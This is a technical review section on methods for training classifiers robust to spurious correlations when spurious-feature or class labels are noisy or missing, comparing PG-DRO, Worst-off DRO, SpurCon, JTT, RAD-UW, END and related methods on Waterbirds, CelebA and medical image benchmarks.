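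## Which training methods cope with unreliable labels?

Some training methods handle uncertain spurious-feature labels by replacing them with probabilities or by guarding against the worst grouping the labels allow. Others start with a few dozen carefully labelled images and use a model to label the rest. A third group trains without spurious-feature labels and treats the images that a biased model gets wrong as the minority. Errors in spurious-feature labels therefore don't affect training in this third group, but errors in the class labels can ruin it.

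### Probabilities instead of hard labels

Ghosal and Li, who pointed out the Waterbirds images with both land and water in the background, developed a version of group DRO for them called PG-DRO. Each image i has a probability q_ig of belonging to each group g of its class. The objective is

minimise over models θ: the maximum over groups g of [(Σ_i q_ig × loss of θ on image i) / ñ_g + C/√ñ_g], where ñ_g = Σ_i q_ig.

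Here ñ_g is the size of the group when an image can count fractionally, and C/√ñ_g is Sagawa and colleagues' correction for small groups. If every probability is 0 or 1, this is ordinary group DRO.

Suppose an image shows a waterbird on a tree-lined lake, and its background has a 40% probability of being land and a 60% probability of being water. Suppose also that these probabilities, summed over all waterbird images, come to 60 for land and 1,053 for water. If the two groups have equal total weight, this image counts 43% as much as one clearly on land and more than seven times as much as one clearly on water. A hard label would give it one of two weights that differ by a factor of about 18.

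The probabilities come from a classifier that predicts the spurious feature. Ghosal and Li trained this classifier in several ways, then compared group DRO using its hard predictions with PG-DRO using its probabilities. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Images used to train the labelling classifier | Waterbirds, hard | Waterbirds, probabilities | CelebA, hard | CelebA, probabilities |
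|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set with group labels | 88.0 | 91.0 | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| 5% of the validation set | 87.5 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 89.4 |
| Validation set, plus images without group labels | 89.0 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| 5% of the validation set, plus images without group labels | 87.1 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| No group-labelled images | 87.6 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 88.8 |

Using probabilities instead of hard group labels, as PG-DRO does, improves on group DRO by 1.7 to 3 points on Waterbirds and by up to 1.9 on CelebA. Ghosal and Li write that PG-DRO outperforms group DRO in all cases, but one of the CelebA comparisons is a tie. The differences are small for averages over three runs, though nine of the ten favour PG-DRO. In a simulation with 4,000 points and a labelling classifier trained on only 100 of them, the gain was larger, from 82.8% to 90.8%.

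The main weakness is that the probabilities reflect the classifier's confidence, which may have little to do with whether people would agree. If annotators mistook wet sand for water, a classifier trained on their labels can make the same mistake with high confidence.

### Could annotators' votes supply the probabilities?

None of the studies in this section, including Ghosal and Li's, used annotators' vote shares as probabilities, though the PG-DRO formula would work with them unchanged. Vote shares would suit ambiguous images, such as a reed bed that six out of ten people call water, but they would not help with ordinary mistakes.

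In the earlier example, a class has 4,800 majority and 200 minority images, and each annotator mislabels 10% of images at random. On average, a tenth of the votes on a majority image are for "minority". The majority images therefore add 480 to the size of the minority group, while the true minority images add 180. The group's purity is 27%, the same as with hard labels from a single annotator, and collecting more votes per image doesn't improve it. The table compares vote shares with other ways of using three votes.

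| Use of three votes | Purity of the minority group |
|---|---|
| Vote shares as probabilities | 27% |
| Majority vote | 59% |
| Probabilities from the Dawid–Skene model | 77% |
| Minority only if all three agree | 97% |

The Dawid–Skene figure holds only if the model has correctly estimated the annotators' accuracy and the 4% prevalence within the class. With a prevalence that low, an image with a two-to-one vote for "minority" has only a 27% chance of belonging to the minority group. A researcher should therefore find out whether disagreement comes from mistakes or from ambiguity before choosing PG-DRO's inputs.

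### Guarding against the worst grouping

In their work on fairness with noisy groups, Wang and colleagues look for a model that meets its fairness criteria on every grouping that could be the true one, rather than estimating which group each person belongs to. They propose two ways of defining which groupings could be true.

The simpler method uses the total variation distance from their bound. The researcher states how far each labelled group may be from the true group, and the model must meet the criterion on every distribution within that distance. For a criterion such as accuracy, this distance acts as a safety margin, so if it is at most 10 percentage points, a model needs 90% accuracy on the labelled group to guarantee 80% on the true one. In the example with 10% noise and 27% purity, the distance could be up to 73 points, so guaranteeing even 20% accuracy on the true group would require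 93% on the labelled group. The method is therefore of little use for small groups with many false members.

The other method, called soft group assignments, uses a small extra dataset with both noisy and true labels. From this, a researcher estimates how often an image labelled as group k belongs to true group j. Training then has to make the model perform acceptably even in the worst case that these estimates allow. Suppose 50 of 100 images labelled "blond men" show men, and a model classifies 70 of the 100 correctly. In the worst case, all 30 mistakes are on men, so the model gets only 20 of the 50 men right.

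The practical version uses a linear program to find the worst assignment for the current model, then takes a training step to improve the model against that assignment. Wang and colleagues prove convergence only for an idealised version that may take too much computation.

The noisy labels don't need to describe the same thing as the true ones, as long as the extra dataset shows how the two are related. For example, a researcher could use CheXpert's "Support Devices" column as a noisy label for chest drains after checking a sample of images for drains.

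Wang and colleagues tested both methods on tables of personal data, predicting income for 48,842 people from a US census and credit-card default for 30,000 clients in Taiwan. They randomly changed 10% to 50% of the group labels, which recorded race in one dataset and education in the other. As noise increased, models trained in the usual way on the noisy groups increasingly violated the criteria on the true groups. Both robust methods met the criteria on average at every noise level, but they made more prediction errors, especially the distance-based one. Meeting the criteria is not hard in itself, since a classifier that predicts "no" for everyone also meets them. No one has yet tested whether either method improves worst-group accuracy on images.

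### Missing labels

Annotators can also skip images they are unsure about, which leaves labels missing instead of wrong. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, extend group DRO to this case with a method called Worst-off DRO. Images with group labels keep them. For the others, the method searches for the group probabilities that make the worst group's loss as large as possible, subject to the condition

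|average of q_ig over all images − p_g| ≤ ε for every group g,

where p_g is the group's share among the labelled images and ε is a tolerance that the researcher sets. If the true grouping satisfies the condition, the loss that the method minimises is at least as large as the true group DRO loss, so pushing it down also limits the true one.

The guarantee of Lokhande and colleagues needs a large tolerance when there are few labels. For the 508 labelled images in their Waterbirds experiment, their formula gives a tolerance of about six percentage points if the chance of failure is to stay near 5%. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set, so the method could place six times as many images in that group as belong there.

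The results were modest. Lokhande and colleagues kept about 11% of the group labels for Waterbirds and 5% for CelebA. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the smallest group.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60 | 45 |
| Group DRO on the labelled images only | 44 | 40 |
| DRO on high-loss images, no group labels | 65 | 39 |
| Worst-off DRO | 65 | 49 |
| Group DRO with all labels | 83 | 80 |

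These numbers are far below those of PG-DRO with a similar share of labels, partly because Lokhande and colleagues, when tuning, first selected the five settings with the best overall accuracy and only then looked at the minority group. They also avoid predicting anyone's group, because guessing a person's race or gender could violate their privacy. Backgrounds and rulers raise no such concern, so there is no need to ignore what the image shows about them.

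Worst-off DRO treats every label as correct and estimates group sizes assuming that labels are missing completely at random. If a researcher removed the labels on which annotators disagreed, the images that still had labels would be unusually clear, and the estimated group shares could be wrong. A larger ε allows for this error but weakens the constraint. Among images without a spurious-feature label, the method also tends to assign those with the highest loss to small groups that already have a high weight. These can include images with a wrong class label, which have a high loss whatever their background.

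### Spreading a few careful labels

SpurCon, the method that Nadir and colleagues tested on skin images, needs only 40 labelled images, ten for each combination of class and spurious feature. Labelling that many well takes a few minutes, even with a second and third opinion on each. A pretrained network, CLIP for birds and BiomedCLIP for medical images, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. SpurCon averages the labelled images' embeddings for each label and gives every other image the label of the closer average. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is higher when two embeddings point in more similar directions.

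Using equal numbers of images from each class matters because, if all the water images showed waterbirds, the two averages would differ in the bird as well as the background, and the labels would partly reflect the class. In tests on Waterbirds, using more than ten images per group hardly improved the results.

The approach assumes that the pretrained network represents the feature clearly enough for two averages to separate it. The inferred labels had an AUC of 97.3% for support devices in CheXpert and 95.4% for the backgrounds in Waterbirds, but only 80.9% for rulers in skin images.

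Groups can be impure even when the AUC is high. The procedure labelled 344 CheXpert images without a finding as showing a device, but the dataset's labels place only 221 images in that group, so at least 36% of the 344 must be false. Among pneumothorax images, it labelled 307 as having no device when there should be 690, so it missed at least 56% of that group. By the earlier reasoning about one-sided errors, the false members threaten group balance more than the missed ones do.

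The next table shows how much the inferred labels contribute by themselves, measured by worst-group accuracy in percent. The first two results come from a logistic regression on the embeddings, first without weights and then with extra weight for groups that are small according to the inferred labels. The last column adds SpurCon's small network, which on Waterbirds uses the bird's species in place of the patient.

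| Dataset | No weights | Weights from inferred labels | SpurCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.1 | 79.4 | 87.1 |
| CheXpert | 35.6 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| ISIC 2020 | 0.0 | 58.6 | 65.0 |

On CheXpert, weighting by the inferred groups accounts for nearly all the improvement. On ISIC 2020, the weights also balance the classes. Fewer than 2% of the images are malignant, so class balancing alone probably explains much of the increase from zero.

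*Spread Spurious Attribute* (SSA, 2022) and *BARACK* (2021) also start from a small labelled set, but they train a dedicated network to predict the spurious feature. SSA trains this network on images with and without group labels, then runs group DRO on the predictions. Its published results appear in the PG-DRO table as the hard-label figures for classifiers that also used images without group labels. On Waterbirds, SSA reached 87.1% with about 60 group-labelled images and 89.0% with all 1,199. On CelebA, it reached 86.7% with just under 1,000 and 89.8% with nearly 20,000.

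Nadir and colleagues compared SpurCon with several methods, but not with these two, so it isn't clear whether averaging works as well as training a network. Averaging takes much less compute and has almost nothing to tune. But a trained network can learn to detect a feature that a general-purpose network barely represents, which could matter for rulers.

Both approaches depend on a few labels being right, but with so few images to label, a researcher can replace any on which annotators disagree. The averages then come from clear cases, and a fixed rule classifies the ambiguous ones. The rule is at least consistent, even if some people would label those cases differently.

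### Learning from a biased model's mistakes

If a model classifies birds mainly by their background, most of its mistakes will be on birds with an unusual background for their class. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) uses these mistakes, rather than spurious-feature labels, to find minority images. It trains one model, collects the training images it gets wrong, and trains a second model on a dataset in which those images appear many times.

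Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), from LaBonte and colleagues, retrains only a network's last layer. In its simplest version, it takes the held-out images that the original network misclassifies with the highest loss, selects equal numbers from each class, and continues training the last layer on this small set.

RAD-UW, from Stromberg and colleagues, also keeps the network fixed. It trains a separate, heavily restricted linear classifier, then trains a new last layer on all the images, multiplying the loss by a factor c for those the classifier got wrong.

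The first classifier is restricted by a strong ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and pushes most of them to zero. If the spurious feature is the easiest way to predict the class, a classifier limited to a few features should rely on it. Kirichenko and colleagues use the same kind of penalty on group-balanced data, where the spurious feature no longer predicts the class, so the penalty should favour the core features instead.

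These methods train without spurious-feature labels, so noise in those labels can't affect training. RAD-UW gets 83.5% worst-group accuracy on CelebA at every noise level. Stromberg and colleagues claim in their abstract that it beats methods that use group labels even when only 5% of those labels are wrong. The table shows its lead, in percentage points, over the better of group downsampling and group upweighting.

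| Dataset | RAD-UW accuracy | Lead at 0% noise | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 83.5% | −2.6 | −0.6 | +0.5 | +4.7 |
| CMNIST | 94.1% | −1.6 | −0.7 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Waterbirds | 92.5% | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| CivilComments | 81.6% | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

At 5% noise, RAD-UW beats the group methods only on Waterbirds and CivilComments. It also beats them on these two datasets without noise, and there even correct group labels didn't improve on class balancing. On MultiNLI, Stromberg and colleagues report that RAD-UW matches the group methods at 5% noise and beats them at 10%.

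On CelebA with 5% noise, RAD-UW scores 83.5%, compared with 82.6% for group upweighting and 84.1% for group downsampling. The paper's second set of downsampling runs gives 81.6%, or 83.8% with averaging over ten selections. The comparison at 5% is therefore inconclusive, and the paper's text more cautiously claims an advantage for RAD-UW on CelebA from 10% noise. If the agreement on gender between Wu and colleagues' two annotators implies an error rate near 1%, group labels are still the better choice for that feature, at least if the errors are random.

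Stromberg and colleagues also tuned RAD-UW over more settings than the group methods. Using held-out images with correct group labels, they chose among 20 strengths for each of its two penalties and five values of c, or up to 2,000 combinations, compared with 20 settings for the group methods. Noisy tuning labels may do more harm to a method with this many settings.

### When the mistakes don't reveal the minority

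The first model must rely on the spurious feature enough to misclassify minority images. If it learns the core features first, it will misclassify images that are hard for other reasons, such as blur or an unusual pose. Training longer does not necessarily help, because a large network can eventually fit every training image, which leaves no mistakes to collect. Lokhande and colleagues therefore regard the length of the first stage as a crucial setting for JTT and warn that a failed first stage ruins the second.

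Stromberg and colleagues tested this dependence in RAD-UW by replacing the ℓ1 penalty on the first classifier with an ℓ2 penalty, which shrinks the weights but leaves most of them nonzero. Worst-group accuracy fell from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments. It changed by less than half a point on Waterbirds and CMNIST. Changing the penalty in the last step instead lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA by about one point.

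CelebA also shows that the usual explanation is too simple. Only 24% of women in the training set are blond, so a classifier that used only gender would be most accurate if it labeled everyone non-blond. It would then misclassify every blond person, 94% of whom are women, and giving those examples extra weight would only balance the classes. Balancing the classes gives about 74% worst-group accuracy. RAD-UW does better, so its first classifier presumably uses some hair information too and misclassifies blond men more often than blond women.

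Weak spurious correlations are even harder to handle. On MultiNLI, Stromberg and colleagues could not reproduce the published result for SELF, and they suggest that the link between negation words and contradictions may be weaker than the correlations in the other datasets. Ghaznavi and colleagues had a similar problem on MultiNLI, where a standard model's predictions did not separate the groups. In medical images, a heavily restricted classifier might fail to detect a thin tube that a full network could still learn to rely on.

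### When the class labels are wrong

A model's prediction can disagree with a label because the image is unusual or because the label is wrong. Methods that learn from a model's mistakes can't distinguish these cases.

Suppose a dataset has 9,600 majority and 400 minority images, and the first model classifies entirely by background. With correct class labels, its mistakes are exactly the 400 minority images. Now suppose 10% of the class labels are flipped. The model's predictions no longer match the labels of 960 majority images, which are added to the set of mistakes, but they do match the wrong labels of 40 minority images, which are removed from it. Only 360 of the 1,320 images in the set, or 27%, are now from the minority.

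This is the same purity as with 10% noise in the spurious-feature labels, but the harm is greater because the 960 majority images have the wrong class label. If p is the share of flipped labels, and the second stage gives the mistakes c times the normal weight, then wrong labels outweigh correct ones among majority images when

p × c > 1 − p.

When c is above 9 with 10% noise, or above 4 with 20% noise, the second model learns to give the wrong answer on typical images.

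In *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, Oh et al. (2022) flipped class labels at random and found a collapse of this kind. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. END is their method.

| Dataset | Method | 0% of class labels wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard training | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| Waterbirds | JTT | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
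| Waterbirds | SSA | 88.7 | 87.2 | 80.3 | 74.7 |
| Waterbirds | END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| CelebA | Standard training | 48.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
| CelebA | JTT | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 15.1 |
| CelebA | SSA | 89.9 | 73.5 | 67.4 | 63.2 |
| CelebA | END | 82.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 77.8 |

At 20% noise on Waterbirds, JTT's average accuracy was 13.5%, much worse than guessing between two classes. This is consistent with JTT having learned the wrong labels. On CelebA at the same noise level, its results had a standard deviation of 36 points across runs.

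SSA did better, but it still lost 16 points on CelebA at 10% noise. Although it relies on group labels instead of a model's mistakes, a wrong class label still puts an image in the wrong group. Group DRO then focuses on groups with high loss, and wrong class labels raise a group's loss.

### Uncertainty instead of mistakes

END selects images by its first model's uncertainty rather than its mistakes. This model uses a loss function that limits the influence of wrong labels, so it should remain confident about a typical waterbird on water even if the image is labeled "landbird". A waterbird on land gives the model conflicting evidence and should leave it uncertain. END measures this uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which for two classes is highest at 50% each. It then trains a second model on a dataset in which the images with the highest entropy appear several times.

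Oh and colleagues penalise overconfident predictions and average over many versions of the first model to make the uncertainty more reliable. On Waterbirds with 30% of the class labels wrong, up to 30% of the selected images came from the minority groups, which make up 5% of the training set. Their claim that END consistently outperforms the other methods holds at 20% noise and above, but SSA did better on Waterbirds at 10% noise and on both datasets without noise.

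Selecting images by uncertainty also has a drawback when the class is ambiguous. The first model's predictions would probably be uncertain for hair between blond and light brown, so END might select many of those images regardless of the person's gender. Randomly flipping labels does not test this, because it doesn't make the images more ambiguous.

### Correcting the class labels first

Another option is to correct the class labels and then run the usual method. In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) replace each class label with the majority label among the image's nearest neighbours in the network's feature space, then apply RAD or SELF. If 20% of labels are wrong at random and an image's 15 nearest neighbours all belong to its true class, the majority label is wrong 0.4% of the time.

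Stromberg and colleagues explain why a noise-robust loss would not be enough for RAD or SELF. When the first model resists wrong labels better, it more reliably predicts a different label for mislabeled examples, so more of them are added to the set of mistakes. SELF makes this worse by keeping the images with the highest loss. They report that correcting the labels first substantially improves both methods under class-label noise.

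Neighbour voting depends on a network that places images of the same class close together. The experiments used networks trained on correct class labels, although Stromberg and colleagues cite work suggesting that features are fairly robust to noise. Minority images are most at risk of being relabelled wrongly. If a waterbird on land lies closer to landbirds on land than to other waterbirds, the vote changes its correct label to "landbird". The biased classifier's prediction then matches the new label, so the image no longer counts as a mistake.

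The same procedure is less suitable for correcting spurious-feature labels. Learning to tell birds apart does not require a network to group images tightly by background, so an image's neighbours may show both land and water. SSA avoids this problem by training a separate network for the spurious feature, while SpurCon uses features from a general-purpose network.

If the annotators of Wu and colleagues made independent, symmetric mistakes about blond hair, their error rate was about 5%. Flipping 5% of the class labels in the 10,000-image example would lower the purity of the mistakes to 44%. Training on CelebA without the gender labels would mean relying entirely on the hair labels, which are less reliable.
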